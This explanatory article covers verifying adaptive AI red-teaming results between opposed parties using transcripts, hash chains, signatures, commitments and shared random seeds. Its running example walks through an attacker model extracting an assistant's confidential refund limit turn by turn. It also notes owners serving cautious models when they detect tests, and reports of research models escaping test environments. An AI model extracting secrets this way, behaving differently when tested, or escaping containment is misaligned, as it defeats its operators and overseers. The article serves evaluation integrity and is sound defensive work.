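# Reproducing adaptive AI red-teaming runs between parties: transcripts, seeds, cryptographic commitments and replay

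## What an adaptive red-teaming run is and what a second party may want to reproduce

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, it mostly means trying to get an answer or action that the developer meant to prevent. People can do this by hand, but another language model can also do it by writing a message, reading the reply, and writing its next message based on that reply. A test that works this way is called an adaptive red-teaming run. It is awkward for anyone else to check because most of its questions are written only after the tested model has answered earlier ones.

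A run has three parts. The attacker is the model that writes the probes, together with its code and prompts. The target is the model under test, including its filters, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). The judge is a model or rule that determines whether the target's answer counts as a failure. The main figure reported is usually the attack success rate, the share of test goals on which the attacker obtains an answer judged a failure.

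A government institute in one state might test a model owned by a company in another. Its test plan has 200 goals, with ten turns for each. In each turn, the attacker sends one message and the target replies in about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). That makes 2,000 replies and about 600,000 tokens of target text. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026), which presents a framework for tests of this kind, used a similar number of turns, with 200 goals from the public HarmBench collection and at most seven turns for each. Its judge graded answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 4 or 5 counted as a success.

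### One goal, turn by turn

Suppose the target is an online shop's assistant. Its system prompt contains the largest refund that staff may grant without a supervisor's approval and an instruction to keep that figure confidential. The goal is to get the figure.

On turn one the attacker asks for the refund limit. The target declines and says that refund limits are internal, which confirms that a limit exists. On turn two the attacker therefore poses as a customer with a large claim and asks who handles such claims. The target replies that a supervisor does, so on turn three the attacker asks whether a $400 claim would go to a supervisor. The target says no. The attacker tries $600 on turn four and the target says yes, so the attacker tries $500 on turn five. Each further reply halves the range, and after turn ten the attacker knows the limit to within about three dollars.

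No single reply contains the figure, so the judge has to decide whether ten replies that jointly reveal it count as a disclosure. A stricter definition of disclosure would turn this failure into a pass. Dou and Yang faced a version of this problem because they kept each attack method's original scoring prompt, and they warn against ranking the methods directly on the resulting rates.

Almost every message in the conversation depends on the reply before it. The attacker would have tried a higher amount on turn five if the target had answered no at $600, and might have tried an entirely different approach if the target had refused on turn one without mentioning limits.

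With a fixed question list, by contrast, question 57 is the same whatever the target answered to question 56, so anyone who has the list can send it again and compare the two sets of answers. A second party can also resend the attacker's recorded messages, but this is a much weaker test than it looks, because the target may answer differently. If the target now says that a $400 claim does go to a supervisor, no working attacker would follow that answer with the next recorded message, about $600.

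Testers accept this because fixed lists miss things. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues wrote in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that commonly used static benchmarks "face validity challenges", meaning doubts about whether they measure what they should. Dou and Yang observe that suites such as HarmBench standardise the goals and labels but do not model the back-and-forth. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents, whose output is a trajectory of decisions, tool calls and state changes. It also treats prompt formats and generation settings as part of what an evaluation measures. For a second party, the test is therefore the procedure that wrote the 2,000 recorded messages, rather than the messages themselves.

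### How the target produces a reply

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. Code called the sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. At temperature *T* the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

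*p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)*

Suppose the model has written "A supervisor handles claims" and, for the next token, gives "above" a probability of 0.7, "over" 0.2 and "like" 0.1. Temperature 1 leaves these as they are. Temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and temperature 2 flattens them to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the sampler always takes the most probable token.

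A single different token matters because every later token depends on it. Suppose two independent runs pick the same token 99% of the time at each position, provided their text has matched so far, which is a generous assumption. A whole 300-token reply then matches with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and all ten replies for one goal match with a probability below one in a trillion. The attacker, usually a language model with its own sampler, adds more variation. Most of the differences will be harmless rewordings, but some will change the search. A reply with "claims above $550" ends it at once, while one with "claims like yours" sends the attacker in a different direction. Recording the seed, the number from which a sampler derives its random choices, removes only part of this variation.

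So word-for-word agreement is a demanding standard. Agreement on the outcome of each goal is looser, and agreement on the overall success rate is looser still. Dou and Yang ran one attack method through their own framework, AJAR, and through PyRIT, an existing red-teaming toolkit, on the same 200 goals and with the same limit on turns. The success rates were 91.0% and 87.5%, a difference of seven goals. But 22 goals succeeded only under AJAR and 15 only under PyRIT, so 37 of the 200 ended differently. The two frameworks manage the conversation differently, and Dou and Yang report no second run of identical code, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to chance. Still, a second party who demands the same outcome on every goal could reject a result even when the overall success rate is closely reproduced.

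### Why the two parties cannot just trust each other

Between colleagues this would be only a nuisance, because one could send the other the code to run and they could argue about any differences. The running example is harder because the parties have opposed interests and each has something to hide.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. It describes verification as a way to detect violations, deter them, and let compliant parties show that they comply. *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, by the civil-society project CADE, describes a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board under which verification should also cover whether safety tests were properly conducted. If a treaty, or permission to sell a model abroad, depends on an attack success rate, both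 sides have a reason to care what rate the test produces.

A tester can inflate the attack success rate without falsifying any transcripts. They can drop conversations that went nowhere, loosen the judge's criteria after reading the answers, or let an engineer improve the attacker halfway through. They can also run the test five times and report only the best run. If each of the 200 goals succeeds independently with probability 30%, the best of five unmanipulated runs will show a success rate of nearly 34% on average.

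The model owner can call an embarrassing transcript a fabrication. It can also cheat in advance by giving the tester a more cautious model than the one its customers use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests that a dishonest developer might recognise a test from the prompts or the network address and answer it with something else, but adds that recognising tests may be difficult. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes an owner who complies only when detection is likely, which seems a sensible assumption about the tester too.

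Exchanging everything would settle most of these disputes, but neither side will agree to it. The model is the owner's main asset. Harack and colleagues describe a general tradeoff that states face between transparency and security, in which the information that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. The tester also has secrets to protect, though they are less obvious. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of a model's insight into biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that an owner who knows the questions can "teach to the test". Similarly, an owner with a copy of the attacker can train the target specifically against it.

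The owner also has reason to worry about secret tests. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier using hidden questions to check whether a model recognises a certain military camouflage pattern, which would reveal a weakness unrelated to the agreement.

Giving the tester access to the model does not resolve any of this. In the running example, the tester has access and reports a number, but everyone else still has to take the tester's word for it. Brookings made this point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published after leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Voluntary disclosures are also hard to check. *Who checks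 what AI can do?* (Holz, 2026), an article in the journal *Science*, discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. People outside those companies could not reproduce or verify what had happened.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, ranked by how little the auditor must take on trust from the company. They judge the top two not yet feasible, including the highest, at which the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Resolving a dispute between states also requires protection against a dishonest tester.

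### Four claims, and what supports each

When the tester publishes its rate, the owner can object in several ways, and each objection attacks a different claim.

| Claim | The owner's objection | What supports the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record is genuine and complete | The tester edited the conversations or left some out | A signed transcript in which any later change leaves a trace |
| The tester fixed the attacker beforehand | The tester kept adjusting the attacker until it worked | A commitment: a short value, published in advance, that fixes a secret without revealing it |
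| The recorded answers came from the stated model | Some other model wrote them | A check of the recorded tokens against the stated model, or a hardware-signed statement of which software was running |
| A fresh run would give a similar result | The result was a fluke | A new run from the committed starting point, and a statistical comparison of the success rates |

The tester may care as much as the owner about establishing which model was run, because the tester loses out if the owner quietly swapped in a more cautious one. In the basic check Cankaya describes, a verifier takes an input, repeats the computation, and compares the result with the output the owner claims. But honest repetitions can differ slightly, so an owner whose output doesn't match can blame ordinary hardware noise.

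A successful fresh run does not prove the tester's other claims about the original run. A tester who had privately measured the true rate could invent 200 conversations to match it, and an honest new run would then agree with the forged record. The other mechanisms have similar gaps. An intact transcript may record an attacker that an engineer steered by hand at every turn, and a tester can commit to its attacker and still make up the target's answers.

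Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether a model's outputs were produced as the owner declared and whether those outputs have the required properties. Here, the first question is whether the stated model wrote the 2,000 replies, and the second is whether the judge was right to count, say, 60 of the 200 goals as failures. Although this distinction applies well here, many of their tools don't, because they were designed for computations that occupy thousands of AI chips for months, and 600,000 tokens would fall within the margin of error.

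How many of the four claims a second party needs depends on what the tester says it found. If the tester says only that the shop's assistant gave away its refund limit once, an authentic record and proof of which model answered are enough, however often the tester tried or adjusted the attacker. If the tester says the attack works on 30% of goals, the second party needs all four claims. An owner who wants to show that the limit never leaks has the hardest task because, as Harack and colleagues note, absence is much harder to demonstrate than presence. Zero successes on 200 goals would show only that this attacker failed with ten turns per goal.

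## Recording the run: what a transcript must contain and how tampering is detected

If the model owner disputes the tester's attack success rate, both parties will first check the transcript, an ordered record of every message, setting, tool result and judgment in the run. The transcript may not settle the dispute, either because someone altered it or because it lacks the detail needed to explain the result. Missing detail causes problems even between parties who trust each other, as three governments found in 2024.

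### One model, three scores

In October and November of that year, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

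The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and to output parsing, the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. A token limit can cut off a solution before the model states its answer, and a parser that expects one format can mark a correct answer in another format wrong. After the institutes aligned their token limits and parsing, the same model's maths score in Singapore rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the 96.4% in the US and 94.8% in the UK.

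The same settings can distort a red-teaming result. If the tester caps replies at 300 tokens and the target writes a long refusal before complying, the judge sees only the refusal. Prompt wording also affects results. The three institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

All this happened with a fixed question list and a model that each institute could test itself. In an adaptive run against a privately held model, the second party may have only the transcript.

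### What to write down

| Field | What to keep | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | Exact text and token IDs on both sides | Identical text can hide different tokens |
| System prompts | Those of attacker, target and judge | A changed instruction can change every later turn |
| Versions | Exact model snapshots and software releases | One product name can cover several models |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, token limits, seed and other sampler settings | They affect what the model writes and where it stops |
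| Tools | Every call, its arguments and its result | The target may have acted on a false or failed result |
| Attacker's search | Its notes and every continuation it abandoned | A ten-turn success may have taken forty attempts |
| Judge | Its prompt, full verdicts and pass mark | The same answer can pass under one rule and fail under another |
| Errors | Failed requests, timeouts and retries | A retry gives the attacker another draw |
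| Timestamps | When each message left and arrived | They show whether the owner updated the model mid-run |

The transcript should include token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens inside a model, because software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. In an example from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, "HAVING" can be "H" plus "AVING" or "HAV" plus "ING". Anyone who later tests whether the stated model wrote the answers needs the token sequence that was actually produced. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option for getting the exact IDs of both prompt and reply from vLLM, a program for running language models. In the running example, only the owner can switch on such an option for the target.

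Existing test software records much of this. Inspect is an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its record of a model call, set out in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, has fields for the input messages, available tools, generation settings, output, retries, errors and completion time. Another field shows whether the answer came from a cache. A cached answer is a copy of an earlier one, so counting it as a fresh reply would make the target look more consistent than it is.

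Testers should check the logging defaults before the run starts. Inspect normally keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail, according to UK AISI's *Eval Logs*. This saves storage, but an option keeps them for every call. For a run with 2,000 target replies, a tester who expects a dispute should turn that option on.

### What is usually missing

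A tester can save only what it receives. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the owner may show outsiders only a summary of it or nothing at all. The owner's servers may also run filters that block a message before the model sees it or replace the reply afterwards. The tester may be unable to tell a filter's refusal from the model's. If the owner later sells the model without the filter, the model might answer requests that were refused in testing, so the owner would need to label which component produced each reply.

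Test software can unintentionally leave events out of a transcript. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the records kept by harnesses, the programs that connect a language model to its tools. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts a single tool call per reply. When a model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for one call, but saves neither the rejected reply nor its own request. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps from this or a similar cause, though they looked complete. An attacker program that discards badly formatted drafts could leave the same kind of gap.

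Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, offers a way to measure such shortfalls. The metric asks whether a record contains enough to reconstruct the decision on which a safety claim depends. Its released version checks twelve fields:

- the purpose of the test and the decision it informs
- the tasks and samples covered
- the exact model version
- the prompts and agent set-up
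- tools and permissions
- raw messages and tool calls
- the identity of the scorer or monitor
- errors, retries and timeouts
- a transcript with a handle for replaying the run
- notes on policies and on replay under changed conditions
- checks for leaked test data and for gaming of the score
- a statement of remaining uncertainty

A field counts as 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and a record's score is the average across its fields. Two public records of AI agents, one writing code and one researching on the web, each scored 0.458, with three fields present, five partial and four missing. A log from Inspect scored 0.667. Solozobov's hand-built artificial record scored highest, at 0.833, but it still lacked what a second party would need to replay a decision under changed conditions.

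Four records are too few to judge how good such logs are in general, and the average hides differences in the evidence. The coding and web research records got the same score, although the coding record didn't identify any scorer and the web research record did but had weaker evidence of the raw messages and tool calls. Solozobov's fuller design would report the weakest property that a claim depends on, which seems more useful to someone checking that claim. It would also treat reasoning that outsiders cannot inspect as absent, but mark it separately from data that nobody recorded.

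Neither version tests whether the contents are true. A forger who filled in every field would score very well.

### Making changes visible

Careful reading will not catch most forgeries. Dai and colleagues removed, rewrote or added one item in each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered copies. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, in panels of three, did worse than either model, flagging 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

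A hash function can make changes to a log detectable. It turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same value, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. The method works only if nobody can find two different texts with the same value.

A hash chain links the turns of a conversation by including each turn's hash in the calculation of the next:

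*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)*

Here *H* is the hash function, *rᵢ* is the full record of turn *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value *h₀* is a string of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on everything that came before it.

This table shows three turns from the attack on the shop's assistant, in which the attacker is searching for the refund limit. After the run, somebody changes the target's answer in turn 2 from "yes" to "no". The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

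| Turn | Content of the record | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Target denies that a $400 claim needs a supervisor | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Target confirms that a $600 claim does (altered to a denial) | a940 | e07d |
| 3 | Target confirms that a $500 claim does | 52fb | 19c6 |

A checker who recomputes turn 2 gets e07d, while the log still has a940, so the chain breaks there. The forger can replace a940 with e07d, but then turn 3's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from a940. Repairing turn 3 changes the final hash to 19c6. If the other party wrote down the original final hash, 52fb, when the run ended, it can show that the log has changed.

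A forger can rebuild the whole hash chain without being detected if nobody else has the final hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, provides a way to copy the latest hash to outside storage so that such a rebuild can be detected.

The parties also have to agree on exactly how to write a record, since an extra space would change its hash. *RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026), a draft specification for signed records of AI runs, fixes the order of fields and the spacing before hashing. It also hashes the content of each event separately and puts only that hash into the chain. Either party can then withhold a dangerous answer, such as one on biological weapons, without breaking the chain. But anyone can still work out a short answer by hashing guesses such as "yes" and "no" and seeing which one matches, unless the hashed content also includes random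 data.

### One value for 200 conversations

If each goal has its own chain, the run ends with 200 final hashes. A Merkle tree reduces them to one by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single value, the root, remains. With four conversations *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* (each letter standing for a final hash), the root is:

*R = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )*

To show a regulator the conversation with hash *c* while keeping the other three secret, the tester hands over that conversation and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes *d* and *H(a ‖ b)*. The regulator computes *c* from the conversation, hashes it together with *d*, hashes *H(a ‖ b)* together with the result, and checks that the final hash equals *R*. An inclusion proof for one of 200 conversations needs at most eight hashes, or 256 bytes.

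The tester can show an outsider one disputed conversation without revealing the other 199, which is useful when the test questions are sensitive. The owner has already seen all 200 because its server answered them.

### Signatures from both sides

Hashes alone don't show who produced a record, so the parties also need digital signatures. The signer computes a signature from the data and a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody should be able to produce a valid signature without the private key, and a signature on one text is not valid for any other.

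In the running example, each turn could work like this:

1. The tester sends the attacker's message together with the previous hash, and signs both.
2. The owner's server checks the signature and produces a reply. It then computes the new hash from the previous hash, the message, the reply and the settings used, signs the new hash, and sends everything back.
3. The tester recomputes the hash from what it received. It signs this hash along with its next message, which confirms that it got the reply.

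The last turn needs a closing signature from the tester because no message follows it. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, so two signatures for each of 2,000 turns take up 256 kilobytes.

A model's owner can hide an embarrassing reply by having its server withhold the reply and report a timeout. Signing replies doesn't expose this, because the other party receives no signature to check. The server could sign a receipt for each request before it starts generating, which would at least prove that a reply is missing. The parties would still have to agree beforehand on whether a missing reply counts as a refusal, a failure of the model or neither.

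### Attackers that try several continuations

Some attacks branch, unlike the linear conversations described so far. At each turn, the attacker writes several candidate messages, tries each from the same point, and continues from whichever gets the most promising reply. With four candidates per turn, a ten-turn attack takes 40 target replies and produces 31 branches, only one of which leads to the final result. If the transcript records only that branch, the attack appears to have taken ten replies instead of 40. Over 200 goals, the transcripts would show only 2,000 of the target's 8,000 replies.

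Ordinary chat creates branches too, because users edit old questions and ask for new answers. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, built a system for this called the Verifiable Conversation Transcript. Its basic unit is one question with its answer, hashed as follows:

*node hash = H(parent hash ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ timestamp)*

When a user regenerates an answer, the new node takes the same parent as the old one, which stays in the record. The system collects the final hashes of a conversation's branches in a Merkle tree, and the roots of all the conversation trees in another tree for the account. After an update, the user and the server both sign the account tree's root instead of signing each question and answer.

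This system suits a searching attacker because removing an unsuccessful branch changes the root of its conversation and then the root of the account, so the old signatures no longer match. Deleting a whole conversation also leaves a record, because the system replaces its root with a hash of the old root, a deletion label and the time. But this depends on the attacker's software recording its candidates as branches of one conversation. If the software opens a new conversation for each candidate, the owner's server receives 40 chats that appear unrelated unless the log links them.

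Making a transcript tamper-evident adds little time or storage. Xing and colleagues tested a Python prototype on an ordinary PC processor, using 20 conversations with about 21 kilobytes of text per exchange. Adding an exchange took about nine milliseconds, excluding the model's own work and network time. Security data added 0.9% to storage, or roughly 200 bytes per exchange. At that rate, the running example's 2,000 exchanges would need about 400 kilobytes of security data. The percentage increase would be higher than 0.9% because the example's messages are much shorter.

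The bigger drawback for red-teaming is that a question is recorded only after the server returns a valid answer, so failed requests are missing from the record. That may be reasonable for a chat archive, but a tester needs to know if one attack message in ten timed out, especially if the attacker then tried again.

### What the signatures prove

People easily confuse three properties that a log may have. Integrity means nobody has changed the record since it was signed. Authenticity means the record is genuine, so the answers recorded as the target's came from the target. Completeness means nothing is missing.

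| Property | Tester's signature on a turn | Owner's signature on a turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | The owner cannot alter the turn unnoticed | The tester cannot alter the turn unnoticed |
| Authenticity | The tester sent the attacker's message | The owner's server returned the reply |
| Completeness | Not shown | Not shown |

Each signature mainly protects the other side. A tester who signs its own log can rewrite it and sign again, so its signature does not protect the owner from the tester. Cardillo's format has this weakness because only the party running the AI signs. The draft states that whoever holds the key can produce a valid record of events that never happened.

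The owner's signature on each reply stops the owner from later calling an embarrassing answer a fabrication. It doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. The server fills in the model's name, and a false name would be signed along with everything else, so identifying the model requires a separate test.

Completeness is harder to ensure, and stronger cryptography on the same log doesn't help. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing can ensure it if the audited party decides what to log.

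The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the tester runs exactly 200 conversations and logs them all. In the other, the tester runs 260, trying some goals twice and logging only the better attempt for each. The 200 logged conversations could be identical in both cases, with the same hashes and valid signatures. A check based only on this log must therefore give the same result in both cases, and certifying the log as complete would be wrong in the second. The check can safely conclude only that the log doesn't show whether conversations are missing.

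Dai and colleagues had a harness falsify its own records as it wrote them, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain still verified for all 28 runs because the records hadn't changed after the harness wrote them. The researchers also kept a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between it and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications.

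In a later test with rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and did not wrongly report altered or invented content in any of 84 untouched records. The model provider's own copies of the 708 model calls in those runs also matched the outside log byte for byte. This match is encouraging for two parties who want to compare logs, though the study covered only five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes.

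Zhao's argument assumes that whoever keeps the second log is accurate and outside the audited party's control. In the running example, the obvious keeper is the owner, who has a stake in the result. But the owner can't invent a conversation, because it can't forge the tester's signature, and if it drops one, the tester still has the signed replies. If the tester hides 60 attempts, the owner can produce them with the tester's signature on every message. The owner would miss them only if the tester had made them through another account, and commitments made in advance are meant to deter unreported runs of that kind.

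This works as long as the two sides have conflicting interests. If both want to hide bad results, for instance because the tester's state wants to approve the model quickly, they can delete the same conversations from both logs and sign what remains. A third state relying on the result would need a log that neither of them keeps.

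## Committing in advance to the attacker, the test plan and the randomness

A signed transcript protects the record of a run once the run has started, but it doesn't show what the tester decided beforehand. Publishing the whole plan in advance would show this, but it would also reveal the attacker to the model owner before the test. A commitment fixes the plan while keeping it secret.

### Hiding and binding

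To commit to a secret message *m*, the tester computes a value *C* from it and publishes *C*. Later the tester opens the commitment by revealing *m* and any other data that went into *C*, and anyone can recompute *C* and compare. The scheme is hiding if nobody can learn anything useful about *m* from *C*, which protects the tester. It is binding if the tester cannot open *C* to a different message, which protects the owner.

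The idea goes back to Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), in which a divorced couple in different cities want to decide by phone who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number *x* and sends Bob *f(x)*, where *f* is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Bob guesses whether *x* is even or odd, and Alice then reveals *x*. She can't change her number after hearing the guess, because *f(x)* fixes it. Blum noted that *f* must be unusually good for this to be fair. Besides hiding *x* itself, *f(x)* must give Bob no hint about whether *x* is even.

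The usual method today uses a hash function *H*:

*C = H(r ‖ m)*

Here *r* is a fresh random 256-bit value, which the tester keeps secret until it opens the commitment. To open *C* to a different message, the tester would have to find a second input with the same hash.

Without *r*, the owner could find many of the tester's secrets by hashing guesses until one matched the published hash. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a single graphics card can hash all of them within seconds. A configuration with 11 possible temperatures, 20 turn limits and 50 plausible attackers is even easier to guess, since there are only 11,000 combinations. If the tester downloaded a public model, the owner might even identify the attacker's weights (the numbers that make up the model) by hashing every popular one. With *r* in the input, the owner would also have to guess its 256 random bits.

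The parties should also fix the length of *r*. Otherwise the tester could later move the boundary between *r* and *m*. For example, if *r* ends in a 5 and the message is "10 turns", the tester could claim that the 5 belongs to the message, making it "510 turns".

### What each side commits to

The tester's commitment should cover every choice that could change the result.

| Item | What to fix | What the tester could otherwise do |
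| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker weights | Every weight file, including small add-ons from fine-tuning | Swap in a stronger attacker |
| Code and container | The program, packaged with all the software it needs | Change how the attacker searches |
| Prompts | The attacker's instructions and examples | Add a trick that worked in practice runs |
| Goals | The 200 goals, or a larger pool and a rule for drawing from it | Drop goals on which the target held firm |
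| Judge | Its version, prompt and pass mark | Loosen the criteria after reading the answers |
| Turn limit | Ten turns, and the number of candidate messages per turn | Give stubborn goals more attempts |
| Stopping rule | When the run ends, and how timeouts count | Stop while the success rate is high |
| Number of runs | How many there will be and how to combine them | Report only the best |

Hashing all this takes little time. An attacker model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in a minute or so. If the attacker runs on another company's servers, the tester doesn't have the weights and so can't hash them. The tester can commit to the version name, but the company would have to commit to the weights.

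The stopping rule is easy to overlook. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested whether an attacker's attacks became less varied as it trained against a defending model. Most of the preparation was exemplary. Tava hashed the test data and stored the design before training, and the software would not start if a hash or a count didn't match. But the length of training depended on the results. The attacks did not meet the criterion for reduced variety at rounds 4 and 8. After seeing promising measurements, Tava decided to stop after round 12, partly for budget reasons, and the final check then met the criterion in all three runs. Tava discloses this and calls the confidence intervals nominal because they don't allow for a stopping point that depends on the data.

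In the running example, suppose the tester uses a 5% significance threshold. If it checks after 50, 100, 150 and 200 goals and stops at the first significant result, chance alone will produce one about 13% of the time.

A hash kept only in the tester's own files doesn't prove when it was made, so the tester has to send it to the owner and get back a signed and dated receipt. The parties should also agree that only this commitment counts. Otherwise the tester could commit to 50 different plans with 50 notaries and later reveal whichever one fits the result.

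At the same time, the owner should commit to the target's weights, system prompt, filters, tools and decoding settings, before it sees any attack messages. Otherwise it could patch the target after the first 50 goals, or claim afterwards that the tester had attacked an outdated version.

### Why a training recipe is no substitute for weights

Committing to the data and code that produced an attacker, but not to its weights, does not determine the attacker, because one recipe can produce quite different ones. Tava trained three attackers with the same method and base model, changing only the random seeds used in training. Against an unchanged defender, success on the first attempt rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. There were only 26 test behaviours, so part of the spread may be noise.

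A tester who had committed only to the recipe could train all three and use whichever gave the result it wanted. Also committing to the training seed would narrow the choice but not remove it, because small numerical differences between machines can change the training outcome.

### Attackers that learn during the run

An attacker that learns from the target's answers creates a further difficulty. The tester can't commit to its later weights in advance because they don't exist yet. Tava's attacker went through 24 updates in each run. The tester can instead commit to the starting weights and the update rule, and then extend a chain after each update:

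*sₖ = H(sₖ₋₁ ‖ cₖ ‖ tₖ)*

Here *cₖ* is a commitment to the weights after update *k*, and *tₖ* is the hash of the transcript so far. The tester sends *sₖ* to the owner before the updated attacker writes its first message. This stops the tester from later claiming that the attacker from update 20 wrote the messages sent after update 5.

Committing to the update rule doesn't stop an engineer from editing the weights between updates. A checker with access to the opened weights could detect this by applying the committed rule to one version, using the recorded conversations, and comparing the result with the next version. The two may differ slightly even if the tester was honest. The tester also has to keep every version, though this needn't take much storage. Tava's updates changed only a small set of added weights, so one copy of the base model would be enough for all 24.

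Some attackers learn by writing notes to themselves, without changing their weights. The same chain works for them, with the notes in place of the weights.

### Seed shopping

Even with everything else fixed, a tester who can choose the seed can choose the result. Suppose the true attack success rate is 30%. Chance alone will give 71 or more successes on 200 goals about 5% of the time. If the tester tries 50 seeds, and each run is independent, the probability of at least one such result is:

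*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92*

The highest success rate among the 50 runs will average about 37%. A tester who wants the target to pass can instead report the lowest, which will average about 23%. Fifty runs use 30 million target tokens, so the target's replies would cost $300 at $10 per million tokens.

Committing to a seed in advance doesn't help if the tester tried the 50 seeds first. The seed has to come from a procedure that neither side controls:

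1. The tester picks a random 256-bit value *a* and sends the owner a commitment to it.
2. The owner picks a random 256-bit value *b* and sends the tester a commitment to it.
3. Both sides open their commitments.
4. Both compute the seed *S = H(a ‖ b)*.

If both parties announced their values without committing first, whoever went second could try millions of values and pick one that gave a convenient seed. The commitments prevent this, and *S* is unpredictable as long as one side chose its value at random. Each commitment should include the name of the party making it, so that neither can copy the other's.

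Both sides must commit to their models and the test plan before step 3. The software can then derive a separate seed for each message by hashing *S* with the goal and turn numbers, so a retry on goal 12 doesn't change the random draws for goal 13. It can also use *S* to select the 200 goals from a committed pool of, say, 2,000, which makes it harder for the tester to pick goals it knows will succeed.

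Even with a joint seed *S*, a tester could repeat the run until it liked the outcome, because the same seed can produce different text each time. The commitment to a fixed number of runs, checked against the owner's log, has to guard against this.

### When one side refuses to reveal

In step 3, one party has to reveal its value first. The other then knows both values and can compute the seed before deciding whether to reveal its own. If it dislikes the seed, it can claim a network failure and ask to start again. With a coin toss, one restart raises its chance of getting the side it wants from 50% to 75%. A party usually can't tell whether a seed favours it, but a tester that has practised on the target would see at once whether *S* had picked easy goals.

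Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages between two parties can remove this advantage. In any protocol of *r* rounds on whose outcome honest parties always agree, at least one side can shift the other's coin away from 50% by at least 1/(8*r* + 2) by quitting at the right moment. For ten rounds that is 1.2 percentage points. Cleve also described a way to reduce the advantage: the parties toss many coins and take the majority. Quitting then spoils only one toss, but the remaining bias shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

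It is simpler to penalize a party for quitting. In Blum's protocol, both sides sign their messages, and a judge can force an unwilling party to finish. Two states may have no such judge, but they can agree that a tester that misses the deadline forfeits its result and an owner that misses it fails the test.

The parties can also make refusing to reveal a value pointless if each side splits its value into shares for, say, five trustees, any three of whom can reconstruct it. The trustees need to know that their shares are consistent, and Torben Pedersen published a commitment scheme for this purpose in 1991.

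Public randomness beacons, which are services that publish fresh random values on a schedule, avoid the exchange. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that issues 512 random bits every minute. For example, the two sides could complete their commitments on Monday and agree that the seed will be the hash of those commitments and the beacon's value at noon on Tuesday. Neither has anything left to reveal, so neither can back out after seeing the seed.

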